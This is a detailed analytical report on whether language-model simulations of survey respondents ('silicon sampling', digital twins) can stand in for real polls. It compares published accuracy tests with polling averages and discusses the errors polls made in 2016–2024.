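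The study is limited as evidence here because the researchers asked each model for percentages directly, without personas, which is not quite silicon sampling. The errors for Donald Trump were also smaller and less consistent, so a shared error on one question doesn't guarantee a shared error on another.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) examines the practice more directly, comparing a slow and a fast way of generating simulated respondents on 27 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of real people. The two methods missed on the same side of the real average for 24 of the questions. If each method had been equally likely to miss high or low, independently of the other, they would have agreed on only about half.

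Using models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives the usual figure among human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3.

With a correlation of 0.77, if a client paid for three simulations that were each typically six points off, their average would still typically be off by about 5.5 points.

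*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found even less benefit when 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. If their errors had been independent, averaging all 15 should have cut the error by a factor of almost four, but it made practically no difference. Forecasting and estimating quantities are different tasks from answering a survey, so the correlations between models' errors may not carry over exactly. But the likely causes, such as learning from similar text, also apply to surveys.

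### Estimates that fall between the two

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), the technique Gelman's team used in Florida, is the hardest method to classify as either a poll or a model. Pollsters use it to estimate opinion in places where they have interviewed very few people. Cerina and Duch, who use the method, trace it to a 1997 paper by Gelman and Little.

The pollster starts with a large set of real interviews, perhaps 10,000 from across a country. A regression then estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, education and past vote, and how much each district differs from what those traits would predict. Finally, in the step called post-stratification, the pollster uses the census to count how many people of each type live in a district and adds up their predicted answers.

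The "multilevel" part sets how much a district's own interviews count towards its estimate. If districts typically differ from their predicted support by 5 points, n interviews in a district get a weight of roughly n/(n + 100), and the prediction gets the rest. Suppose the model predicts 50% support for a policy in a district where 12 of the 16 people interviewed favour it. The interviews get a weight of 14%, so the published estimate is about 53%, although 75% of the people interviewed there were in favour. With 400 interviews, their weight would be 80%. A district with no interviews gets the prediction as its estimate.

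A map of such results can look as if someone had polled every district, which is why Silver Bulletin objects to calling them polls. Recht makes a similar complaint in a post copied by Theory of Computing Report, saying that pollsters using MRP put a lot of "simulated reality" into their numbers. That phrase fairly describes the estimate for the district with no interviews.

But the prediction still comes from recent interviews with people in other districts. If voters without degrees across the country turn against the policy, the next round of interviews will show it, and the estimate will fall in every district where many of them live. If one district turns against the policy because its hospital has closed, the model will mostly miss the change. A simulation could miss both changes, unless its training text or the news it was given happened to point to them.

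MRP can also produce good estimates from quite poor samples. Cerina and Duch (2023) added a correction for badly unrepresentative samples and found that it performed about as well as random sampling in a wide range of scenarios. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch used social media conversations as a "virtual sample of voters" to predict the 2020 presidential vote. No pollster questioned those people, but they did write the posts, which therefore provided at least some new information.

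Researchers can also start from a simulation and correct it with interviews. In *Polls Without People*, Recht describes the general method, called survey calibration. The statistician predicts everyone's answers, interviews a sample, measures how far off the predictions were for those people, and adjusts the total by that amount. Recht adds that if you really believe in the prediction model, you can skip the correction. Companies that publish pure simulations leave out this correction.

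*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) tests this kind of correction with language models. With as few as 100 human responses, about 1% of a full survey, the researchers could bring the bias of their estimates within 5%. The guarantee covers only the corrected total, not the simulated answers used to produce it.

How much the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts individuals' answers. Suppose again that it is six points too high, and a pollster interviews 100 people to correct it. The interviews alone would have a margin of error of 9.8 points. If the simulation gives the right answer for 80 of the 100, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 8.7 points, which is only slightly better. If it is right for 90 of them, the margin is about 6.1 points, as good as interviewing roughly 260 people. With a model that good, the hybrid samples that Manoel Horta Ribeiro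 praised to Key would be fairly impressive, though the pollster would still need the 100 interviews to find the six-point error.

### How far the defence goes

"All polls are models" is a good reply to anyone who treats a published percentage as a simple count, or its margin of error as the whole error, but it is a poor defence of simulated polls. Weighted polls and simulations both depend on assumptions, but the answers people give in a weighted poll can prove the pollster's expectations wrong.

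Recht's distinction between measurements and forecasts leads to a similar conclusion. His April post also distinguishes both from a summary of the answers. In the example above, 38% is the summary, 50% is an attempt at measurement, and an estimate of the result of a November referendum on the policy would be a forecast.

Of the three, only the summary uses no modelling, and it is the worst guide to what the country thinks. So using a model can't by itself disqualify a measurement. A thermometer relies on a model of how mercury expands, but it still has to be in the water to measure the water's temperature.

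Recht goes too far when he writes that surveys are becoming more about "what experts believe about society than what society actually is". That may be true of an MRP estimate for a district with 16 interviews, but it isn't true of most national polls, where defensible choices might move a result by a few points and respondents' answers determine the rest. As Wisconsin showed, the choices can matter far more in a primary, when pollsters have little idea who will vote.

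Recht links to Morris's article as evidence that models are replacing conversations with people. Morris concludes nearly the opposite, that a well-run poll is the only instrument that shows what Americans want from their government. He wants pollsters to publish several results under different assumptions and to test their results against traits that have no official count. In Wisconsin, weighting by ideology moved the gap between the candidates by about 11 points even after he had fixed demographics and party. These checks are possible because the interviews exist, and another analyst can count the same answers differently.

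Pollsters' models also need a steady supply of interviews. Morris takes his figures for party membership from a separate Pew survey, averaged over three years. Recht suggests that pollsters could probably predict elections from their models alone. If every pollster did so, those figures would soon be out of date, and so would many of the polls that simulation companies draw on.

Brown, the RealClearMarkets columnist, accepts that AI polls collect no new data. He thinks their best use is in countries without free elections, and he ultimately rests his case on that rather than on the weaknesses of American polls. Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, for instance, nobody could reliably find out whether Iranians would vote to change their government. Brown would build a simulation from Iranian social media, emigrants' writing and consumer data, and argues that an imperfect estimate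 is better than none.

This argument is more interesting because a simulation there would not be replacing a good poll. But errors would also be hardest to notice there, because there are no trustworthy interviews to correct the simulation and no honest vote to test it. An estimate that was 30 points off would look as convincing as one that was 3 points off. An investor might still prefer the estimate to a guess, but should treat it as a guess too.

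Brown is less convincing when he claims that AI polls, unlike the spokespeople who say what their groups think, "are not funded by advocacy organizations with a stake in the answer". Heartland Forward had commissioned Aaru's maternal health poll for its own campaign less than a month earlier.

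## How accurate simulated respondents are

For a client who only wants a prediction, accuracy matters more than whether a simulation counts as a poll. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly tested how closely simulations match what people say or do, and the results range from excellent to nearly useless. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers chose to predict and whether the answer could already have been in the language model's training data.

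### The trouble with testing on the past

Most tests use a survey or an election that is already over. A researcher has a model answer in the role of the people who took part, then compares the simulated answers with the real ones. But developers train language models on news articles and encyclopedias, which include election returns and poll results. If a model predicts 51% for Trump in Pennsylvania, it may be simulating the state's voters accurately, or it may be repeating the result from its training data. Verasight warns that such a test "cannot separate modelling skill from memory", and admits that most of its own earlier tests had this problem.

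In the study that made silicon sampling well known, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies between 2012 and 2020. The model's predicted vote matched the person's real vote 90% of the time. But GPT-3's training data probably included a good deal about the earlier of those elections. Votes are also unusually easy to predict from a person's party, so a rule that assigned every Democrat to the Democratic candidate and every Republican to the Republican would have scored well too.

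Aaru offers to rerun a client's old survey without seeing the results. This is a decent test if the survey was private and asked about something unusual. If it asked about Trump's approval, the model's training data already includes hundreds of published polls on the subject, so hiding the results from the operator doesn't make the test blind.

Tests on past questions also reward tuning the prompt. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that changing only the order of the facts a model was given about each respondent, with the wording unchanged, could move a topline by ten points or more. An operator who knows the right answer can try several orders and keep the most accurate one, perhaps without quite noticing, and that prompt may do no better than the others on the next question.

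An out-of-sample test avoids both problems because the results don't exist yet when the operator makes the prediction. Aaru's forecast of the 2024 presidential election was one such test. According to Silver Bulletin, Aaru's model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin the day before the election, and Trump won all four. But two days earlier the model had put Harris's overall chance of winning at 50.5%, when Silver Bulletin's forecast was 48.2%, so one election is little evidence of which forecast was better. Both forecasts are now out of date because the models have changed so much.

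### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight published the most informative test so far on 18 November 2026. Morris, Leff and Enns simulated voters in 14 competitive Senate races and fixed their forecasts five weeks before the election, so the results could not have been in the model's training data. The test continues a series that Verasight began in August 2025, so it is not a reply to the essay or to the Axios story.

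The researchers started with a table that lists 21 million types of people and the number of each in the population. They adjusted it to match the results of the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. They compared the resulting forecasts with preliminary returns and with polling averages from the day they finalized the forecasts.

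| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Scatter around that lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a miss, with extra weight on large misses. It is the square root of the average squared miss across races. Here, a miss is the error in the gap between the two candidates, so the error in each candidate's share is half as large.

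The scatter row is calculated from the other two rows and doesn't come from Verasight. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the average lean plus the square of the scatter, so the scatter is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1, for the polls. The simulation did worse on both lean and scatter, but about two-thirds of its disadvantage in squared error came from the lean. Apart from the lean, it was nearly as good as the polls at distinguishing the Democrats' stronger states from their weaker ones. That is respectable for a system that conducted no interviews, but the result is only partly due to GPT-6-sol, because the system's starting table already contained information about how people voted in 2024.

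The operator could not have corrected much of this lean, because the polls leaned the same way. Shifting every simulated forecast equally until their average matched the polls' average would have removed only 1.9 points of the 5.7-point lean. The RMSE would have fallen to about 7.1, still higher than the polls' RMSE.

A poll aggregator would probably have gained little by adding the simulation to its average. An equal average of the two would have beaten the polls alone only if their remaining errors had a correlation below about 0.17, and the errors of two forecasts of the same races are probably more correlated than that. Giving the simulation less weight might have helped slightly.

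An estimate of scatter from only fourteen races is typically off by about a fifth through luck alone, so the difference between 6.0 and 5.1 could easily disappear in another test. The counts of correct winners, nine and ten, differ by only one race. The polls did modestly better in this test, which doesn't support the claim that simulations are more accurate.

It also leaves out one of the main advantages of polls, that pollsters can ask again. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, ranked five national pollsters by their final surveys in six close Senate races. The New York Times and Siena missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points, AtlasIntel by 2.4, YouGov by 4.0 and Emerson by 7.2. If the simulation's errors were roughly normally distributed, its average miss on the same scale was about 7 points. The comparison is rough because the races and dates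 differ, but the simulation, made five weeks early, was about as accurate as the worst of these pollsters' final surveys and far less accurate than the best.

Verasight also compared its simulated subgroups with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of a divide right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the divide too small. It was least accurate for young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024.

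Those are the voters whose behavior is hardest to predict from their party. If many of them moved towards the Democrats after 2024, a table matched to the 2024 results would not have shown it, which may explain some of the Republican lean. Nate Silver had warned in April that models would miss such shifts. Polls that interviewed people also generally understated the Democrats' advantage, Keeter (2026) reported for Pew in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*.

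### A simulation that leaned the other way

A second simulation of the midterms erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated respondent a biography and memories of major events, and gave some of them news to read. They then took the model through the stages that survey researchers think people follow when answering a question, first for turnout and then for candidate choice. Finally, they used multilevel regression and post-stratification to turn one week's answers into national and district estimates for the House elections.

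These additions moved the estimate towards the Democrats, compared with personas that had only demographic traits. Judging by the polls, this was the right direction, but the simulation put the Democrats' lead much too high, at 18.7 points against 8.7 in the polling average.

The true error was probably smaller than 10 points, because the polling average was too low. Verasight puts the final averages more than 4 points away from the House popular vote. If the average had still shown an 8.7-point Democratic lead at the end, the real lead would have been around 13 points and the simulation would have been about 6 points too high. That is still a large error for a national vote, where ordinary polls are usually most accurate.

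The direction of a simulation's partisan lean seems to depend at least as much on how the operator builds it as on the language model's own bias. Jonaitis and colleagues describe "leftward bias" as a persistent problem, which fits the claim by Breitbart's Wynton Hall that language models lean left. But Verasight's simulation of the same election was too Republican, most likely because Verasight tied its personas to the 2024 results, while Jonaitis and colleagues relied more on biographies and news.

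Giving simulated respondents news may make them less accurate. In the House simulation, respondents who received news gave the Democrats a larger lead than those who didn't, although the uncertainty was substantial. In an earlier Verasight test, Morris and colleagues found that adding current news made most answers worse, because the agents all moved towards the briefing as if it were an instruction. Real people react to the same story in different ways, and many never see it. These results cast doubt on Aaru's practice of giving its agents news, and on the expectation among some academics that news will fix a model's blind spots.

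### Opinions on policy and current events

Elections are probably the best case for silicon sampling. Pew's Data Labs team tried a wider range of questions in what it described as an experiment to understand an emerging method, and published the results on 30 September. Smith and five co-authors asked digital twins about "timely and topical" subjects and more general ones, tested their factual knowledge and certainty, and compared results across AI models. They concluded that such surveys "do a poor job of estimating the public mood".

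The twins' large errors for Republicans were consistent with earlier studies. Pew Research Center had said in May that those studies found AI worse at representing Republican views than Democratic ones.

Verasight's June test shows in more detail where a simulation succeeds and fails. Morris and colleagues were trying to build the strongest version they could. They took 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised census records, which don't include political views, and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 then gave the probability that each person would choose each answer to 16 questions. The average miss was 6.6 points per answer option, but it varied a great deal:

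| Question | Average miss (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress | 1.8 |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skilled workers | 4.1 |
| Whether the Iran operation was a good use of taxpayers' money | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Tax cuts against social spending | 11.0 |
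| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

On the first two questions, the simulation did about as well as a new poll of 1,000 people. Morris and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 1,000 respondents at random from their real interviews and measuring how far the results differed from those of the full set. They call the performance "genuinely impressive". It is a clear improvement on Morris's first test, from August 2025. According to FlowingData, the models in that test missed by 4 to 23 points on the same two questions.

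Morris and colleagues think the system works when a person's party largely determines their answer. This explains the results in the table better than how recent the subject is. The Iran and Venezuela questions were both about recent military action, but people judge a president's war largely by party, while how much they have heard about a strike depends more on whether they follow the news. Deportation fits this explanation less well, since opinion on it is quite partisan and the error was still 9.2 points.

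The researchers also had to tell the model how often to answer "don't know". Early simulated respondents almost never did, so the June prompt specified rates such as 2–5% on presidential approval and 18–35% on obscure policies. Writing such an instruction requires knowing roughly how real people respond.

Having the model reason step by step through each person's profile reduced the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Little else helped. GPT-5.4 did no better overall than a smaller version, and raising the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 improved the result by a tenth of a point.

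Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the 6.6-point error to the step that estimated people's politics, and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. This probably understates the model's contribution. The squares of independent errors add, so if the first step contributed 3.6 points, the model contributed closer to √(6.6² − 3.6²), or 5.5. Both estimates are rough, because a one-point error in the share of Republicans doesn't produce a one-point error in views on tariffs.

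Simulations were much less accurate on subjects outside politics. In another Verasight test, a simulation using GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other topics, and missed by an average of 14.5 points across 305 answer options. With that many options, each drew only about 17% of people on average, so predicting 0% for every option would have missed by about 17 points, only about 2.5 points more than the simulation did.

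### Why Pew and Verasight found opposite errors

Smith found that digital twins exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, whereas in both Verasight tests some differences were too small. Both findings could be right, because small design choices can push the error in either direction.

The way the operator asks for an answer can exaggerate the gap between groups. Suppose that 80% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats favor a policy, and that the model's estimates match those shares. If the operator asks each simulated respondent for a single answer, the model may give the most likely one almost every time. Nearly all the simulated Republicans will then be in favor and nearly all the simulated Democrats against, so a 50-point gap becomes a gap of almost 100. This would also explain Pew's other finding, that some answers looked nearly universal.

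An older test by Sun and colleagues (2024) had a similar result. *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of the research, reports that 99.96% of simulated Democrats and 99.22% of simulated Republicans voted for their party's candidate, far higher shares than in the real survey.

Verasight asked for probabilities instead. If the model's probabilities are right, the gap will be right too. But the model might give probabilities that are too close to 50%, such as 65% for the Republicans and 40% for the Democrats, which would halve the gap.

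How Verasight built its respondents in June may have added to the effect. It used separate statistical models to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. Suppose that 60% of some group are Republicans and 60% voted for Trump, and that these are nearly all the same people. If the researchers assigned the two traits separately, only about 60% of the group's simulated Republicans would have voted for Trump. The rest would be unusual combinations, such as Republicans who voted for Harris, and the language model would reasonably place them near the middle.

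This would explain a result that Morris and colleagues found paradoxical. The simulation pulled each party's supporters towards an even split, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, but it did not distort the results for Black voters, young people or graduates in this way. Pairing party and past vote wrongly would distort the results by party but leave the number of Trump voters in each demographic group, and therefore the topline, about right. A digital twin avoids this mismatch because it takes its traits from one real person.

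These errors may differ in size, and even in direction, from one company's system to another's. The usual margin of error doesn't account for them. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026), researchers treated GPT-3.5 answers as if they were real survey responses and calculated the usual margin of error for each of 33 questions. The resulting range contained the true average for only about one question (3%). GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models may do better.

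### Right totals from the wrong people

Natalie Jackson of GQR worried about voters who chose both Trump and abortion rights. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a way to test whether a simulation includes people with such combinations of answers. They treat each person's full set of answers as a point and measure how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one. If a survey includes many people who want both lower taxes and more welfare, and the simulation has nobody like them, the distance will be large even when the totals for taxes and welfare are correct.

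All six language models tested on two American surveys failed to cover some of the real respondents. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a very crude method that picks each answer at random in the right overall proportions, ignoring the person's other answers. That method isn't designed to produce believable people, but its respondents vary widely enough that some are close to real people with unusual views, while the language models presumably keep producing the same familiar types.

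The comparison is a little unfair as a guide to what a client should buy, because the crude method needs the real totals, and a client who had those might not want a simulation. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who uses simulated respondents to look for previously unnoticed groups of voters or customers.

Predicting a person's survey answers from their other answers is hard for any method. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave three language models part of each respondent's answers to a 2024 Taiwanese election survey and had them predict the rest, which is much the same task as Electric Twin's. The models were right 52% of the time. A conventional statistical model trained on the same population did about 6 percentage points better, which is a good result for language models with no such training.

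Accuracy in Ku's test ranged from 67% on attitudes toward political parties to 23% on sovereignty. Sovereignty is arguably the most discussed subject in Taiwan's politics, so extensive text about an issue doesn't ensure that a model can predict who holds which view.

Simulation is also least reliable for some of the people pollsters find hardest to reach. Kennedy, Shor and Austin found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* reports better results in Singapore for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much worse results for Malays aged 35 to 44. The models may have been trained on relatively little text by middle-aged Malays.

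### The favorable evidence

The best-known evidence for simulation is the Stanford-led study of about 1,000 people, from which the Gallup and Ipsos projects grew. Researchers interviewed each person at length, built a digital twin from the transcript, had the twin answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and compared its answers with the person's own. The twins scored 85%.

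IPS Commons reported this as "85 per cent accuracy". As *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains, the figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the people's own accuracy when they took the survey again. People often change their answers, so the twins matched fewer than 85% of the original ones. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for instance, a score of 85% means that the twin matched 68%.

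Dividing in this way is fair, since no twin could reliably predict answers that people don't stick to. But it doesn't show how well the twins would estimate public opinion. Between two surveys, some people move towards a policy and others move away from it, so total support often barely changes. If the twins were all wrong about people in the same way, their errors would go in the same direction and wouldn't cancel out.

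Researchers ran five experiments on both the people and their twins, and the same four worked in both groups. Effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98, according to *AI-generated survey data*, though with only five experiments a high correlation can be partly luck. In predicting economic behavior, twins based on interviews did no better than twins based on a simple description of the person, a drawback for companies that want to predict purchases.

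Other digital twins have done much worse at imitating individuals. A 2025 project by Peng and colleagues, listed in *synthetic respondents*, a table of research findings, covered 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people's answers. In September 2026, Gupta reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins still don't replicate the views of the people they copy.

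The score of 85% and the correlation of 0.20 may differ partly because they measure different things. When most people give the same answer to a question, a twin can often be right by giving that answer, even if it has no information about how the person it simulates differs from others. Doing so doesn't raise the correlation. The Stanford twins also drew on long interviews and may have been better.

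Some of the strongest results come from consumer research. Maier and colleagues tested a method on 57 consumer surveys in 2025. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that the method, using GPT-4o, reached 90.2% on what Maier's team calls correlation attainment. The table of research findings seems to describe the same work, and lists the simulated consumers as 90% as reliable as a repeat of the human survey at ranking personal care products. The simulated consumers' answers were too tightly bunched to measure how much people liked each product. A shampoo company could therefore learn which of five ideas to develop first, but not whether enough people would buy any of them.

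Aaru's main public evidence is its work with the consulting firm EY. The two companies reported two cases in which Aaru's estimate was closer than a survey to what people had done. Silver Bulletin points out that nobody had made a prediction in advance and that the document reads like an advertisement. The two cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons the companies made, because a simulation that is usually less accurate than surveys could still be more accurate in about two comparisons out of ten.

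These cases still have some value as evidence, because a real outcome is a better standard than another survey. Aaru could make its argument much stronger by publishing a list of predictions before the outcomes are known.

Ben Warner showed Silver Bulletin a favorable comparison of Electric Twin's system with an academic method. The comparison supports his complaint that academics often test simple systems, but it doesn't show how Electric Twin's system compares with a poll. Warner acknowledges that the system "is not a crystal ball".

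Electric Twin also averages several models' predictions, but when Morris and colleagues averaged GPT's and Claude's predictions in June, the overall error hardly changed. They tested only that pair of models, and Electric Twin may have a better method of combining predictions.

### Who ran the tests

Verasight sells human surveys, so it gains when simulations do badly. In the month of the Senate test, it was advertising that national polls using its data had come within about 2 points of the House popular vote. It also designed the simulation that lost. This conflict of interest matters even if its researchers sabotaged nothing, because a company whose income depended on simulation might have spent another year improving the system.

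Several facts count in Verasight's favor. It published the full June prompt, finalized the Senate forecasts before the election, and reported that its simulation could match a real poll on Trump's approval. Pew, which also interviews people for its surveys, independently reached a similar conclusion. Jonaitis and colleagues set out to make simulated respondents work but reported a 10-point discrepancy.

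The start-ups have the opposite interest, and they have released much less for outsiders to check. A company that believes its own system is better than Verasight's can settle the matter fairly cheaply, by publishing forecasts before the next election and leaving them online afterwards. (Aaru has since taken down its 2024 forecast page.)

### What a client could reasonably use them for

The case for using simulated respondents is strongest when the task is to choose between options, a mistake would do little harm, and somebody will check the result later. A business with 30 product ideas could use simulated consumers to cut the list to five, then ask real customers about those. A pollster could test draft questions on simulated respondents before a survey. The good results on experiments suggest that simulations may also help researchers guess which of two messages will have more effect,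 though researchers would need many more than five experiments to rely on this.

Simulations can give a reasonable estimate of Trump's approval or of which party is ahead, but the estimate is seldom worth paying for while polls on both are free. Simulations might be more useful for filling a short gap between polls, if opinion didn't change, or in a country with good past surveys but few current ones. The estimate would become less reliable as those surveys aged.

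Simulated respondents also save less money than they appear to. Verasight's June system drew on about 15,000 interviews, which the company says would cost around $65,000 to $70,000 to collect on its own panel. A client who already has such data can reuse it for many questions.

The results don't support publishing a simulated figure as a finding about the public, especially on a subject pollsters rarely ask about. Heartland Forward's majority for trust in nurses was only 52.1%. Aaru's system may well be more accurate than the one that missed by 14.5 points on mostly non-political questions, but a 3-point error could still turn that majority into a minority.

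The study's subgroup figures are even harder to use, because a health official reading the summary can't tell whether the simulation overstates or understates the differences between groups. In the simulation, extreme concern about maternal mortality was 22 points more common among Black respondents than among white ones. The real gap is probably smaller if Aaru's system behaves like Pew's twins, and probably larger if it behaves like Verasight's Senate simulation.

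## Whether simulated respondents explain polls that missed Trump's support

ZeroHedge's version of the essay, as Awesome Capital reposted it, has the heading "Fake Polling Also Picked Kamala Harris". The word "also" groups Aaru's simulation with the ordinary polls that had shown Harris ahead in 2024, and the joke about oversampling for Hillary Clinton extends the comparison to 2016. ZeroHedge never explained the connection. A reader could conclude that simulated respondents helped cause the polls' errors, which is almost certainly false, or that simulations make the same errors as polls, which is partly true.

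Aaru had already used the polls' failures to argue for simulated respondents. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) introduced the company as an answer to polls that had failed to predict Trump's win in 2016. Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink said of real respondents, "You never know if someone is telling the truth."

### The record since 2016

The most thorough account of these misses predates the essay. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, compared polls from the last two weeks of each campaign with the results. The figures below are average errors in the gap between the two main candidates. A positive number means the polls were too favorable to Democrats.

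| Year | All offices | National presidential polls | State presidential polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.1 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| 2018 | +0.1 | | |
| 2020 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +4.0 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | | |
| 2024 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +2.6 |

Polls underestimated Republicans in all three elections with Trump on the ballot, but had almost no overall lean in the two midterms between them. In 2012, national polls erred the other way, understating Barack Obama's lead by 3 points. Since the 1930s, polls have underestimated each party about equally often, but they have rarely underestimated the same party in three consecutive presidential elections.

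In 2024, polls understated Trump's support by 0.9 to 2.7 points in the seven swing states, according to The Fulcrum's *Better but not stellar* (2024) by W. Joseph Campbell, who has written a history of polling failures. Other counts differ a little because they use different averages; Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support—again* (2024) gives an average shortfall of 2.6 points in the same states.

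Brookings also points out that the final averages had Harris's share almost exactly right, so the whole error seemed to be in Trump's. This is partly because some voters were undecided. The last national average from FiveThirtyEight, a poll aggregator, had Harris on 48% and Trump on 46.8%, which left 5.2% for undecided voters and minor candidates. When Campbell wrote, with some votes still to count, Harris had 48.1% and Trump 50.1%. Taken literally, these numbers mean that nearly all the undecided voters chose Trump. If they had split evenly, the polls would have had Harris about 1.6 points too high and Trump about 1.6 points too low, as one would expect if the samples included too few Trump voters.

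### Why Trump's voters were missing

Most explanations concern who answers polls. In *Why have polls underestimated Donald Trump?*, written for Pew, Atske (2025) says that the people most likely to respond are now also the most likely to vote Democratic for president. One possible reason is that Trump disparages pollsters and the media, which may discourage his supporters from taking part, as Montanaro (2024) suggests in *The polls underestimated Trump’s support — again. Here’s why*.

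At today's response rates, a small difference in willingness to respond can produce a miss of this size. If voters are evenly divided, and 2% of Harris voters answer a poll but only 1.8% of Trump voters do, Harris voters will make up 52.6% of the sample, which gives her a lead of about 5 points. Weighting by age or education can't remove this error if Trump voters are less willing to answer than Harris voters of the same age and education.

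Pasek and colleagues found something similar in the 2024 polls. In Republican-leaning areas, the polls included too few Republican voters relative to Democrats. The polls also overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters and underestimated turnout among people who had not voted in 2020. Those who did turn out leaned Republican.

Turnout also caused part of the error. It rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had backed Joe Biden, while most pollsters had assumed it would be similar to 2020. Lee Miringoff, who directs the Marist poll, told Montanaro that likely-voter models, the rules pollsters use to predict which respondents will vote, had undercounted the infrequent voters Trump was counting on.

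Trump won voters who decided in the last week by 12 points, but they were no more than 7% of the electorate, according to Brookings. Even if the polls had assumed that this group would split evenly, that would account for only about 0.8 points of their error in the gap between the candidates.

### Whether simulated respondents were in those polls

None of these explanations requires simulated respondents, and the dates nearly rule out such respondents as a cause of the two larger misses, in 2016 and 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3, the model used in the first well-known study of silicon sampling, in mid-2020. Nobody could have used such a model in 2016, and there is no sign that any pollster did in 2020, the year of the largest miss.

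Pollsters could have used simulated respondents by 2024. After that year's election, Pasek and colleagues asked 86 of the busiest polling organizations how they had collected their data, with "AI responses" as one of the options. Of the 38 that answered this question, none said it had used them, and one was not sure. This is decent evidence about established pollsters, but a firm that had secretly invented its respondents would be unlikely to answer honestly, if at all.

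Aaru did have political clients that year. Fink told Albergotti that a campaign in California was relying mainly on Aaru for its polling, but public polling averages don't include private research of that kind. Heartland Forward also hired Aaru in August 2024 to study attitudes to AI in nine states, and news coverage "glossed over" the method. So the press had reported simulated opinion as polling well before the Axios story, but that study wasn't about the presidential race.

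Bots are harder to rule out, because a pollster may not know they are in the sample, and Silver Bulletin says the evidence on how common they are is conflicting. But they would have had to be numerous to cause the 2024 miss. In an evenly divided race, bots that favored Harris by 60% to 40% would have had to make up an eighth of the sample to give her a false lead of 2.5 points.

The pattern of errors doesn't fit this explanation either. If bots were to blame, polls from opt-in panels should have been the least accurate. Pasek and colleagues found no consistent relationship between sample type and error, and polls drawn from official voter lists were occasionally slightly worse than those from opt-in panels. The year's most notorious miss was Ann Selzer's telephone poll of Iowa, which had Harris ahead by 3 points in a state Trump won by 13. AtlasIntel, which recruits online, came within 1.3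 points of the result in all seven swing states.

### Aaru's coin flip

On 2 November 2024, Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, almost even odds, but ZeroHedge wrote that Aaru had "confidently" projected a Harris win. Semafor published Aaru's final odds for the swing states two days later. The table compares them with the average polls and certified results that Pasek and colleagues report.

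| State | Aaru's chance of a Trump win | Average poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 73.3% | Trump +2.3 | Trump +5.5 |
| North Carolina | 62.1% | Trump +1.4 | Trump +3.2 |
| Georgia | 61.8% | Trump +1.6 | Trump +2.2 |
| Wisconsin | 49.1% | Harris +0.7 | Trump +0.9 |
| Pennsylvania | 47.6% | Tie | Trump +1.7 |
| Nevada | 46.6% | Trump +0.6 | Trump +3.1 |
| Michigan | 36.7% | Harris +1.0 | Trump +1.4 |

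Aaru had the wrong favorite in four states, while the polls had the wrong leader in two and a tie in a third. Mendoza (2024), in *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*, reported Fink's reply the day after the election. "A coin flip is a coin flip," he said, and he saw no significant difference between 53-47 and 48-52. His argument holds if the numbers are chances of winning, but if they were vote shares, the difference would be between winning by 6 points and losing by 4.

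Fink has a point about the four states, because the mistakes there were related. A candidate who beats expectations in Michigan will probably beat them in Wisconsin too. If the seven results had been independent, Aaru's odds would have implied only about a 1% chance of a Trump sweep. If they had been perfectly correlated, the chance would have been 36.7%, Trump's odds in his weakest state. The actual chance was somewhere between the two, so the sweep counts against Aaru much less than a tally of wrong calls suggests.

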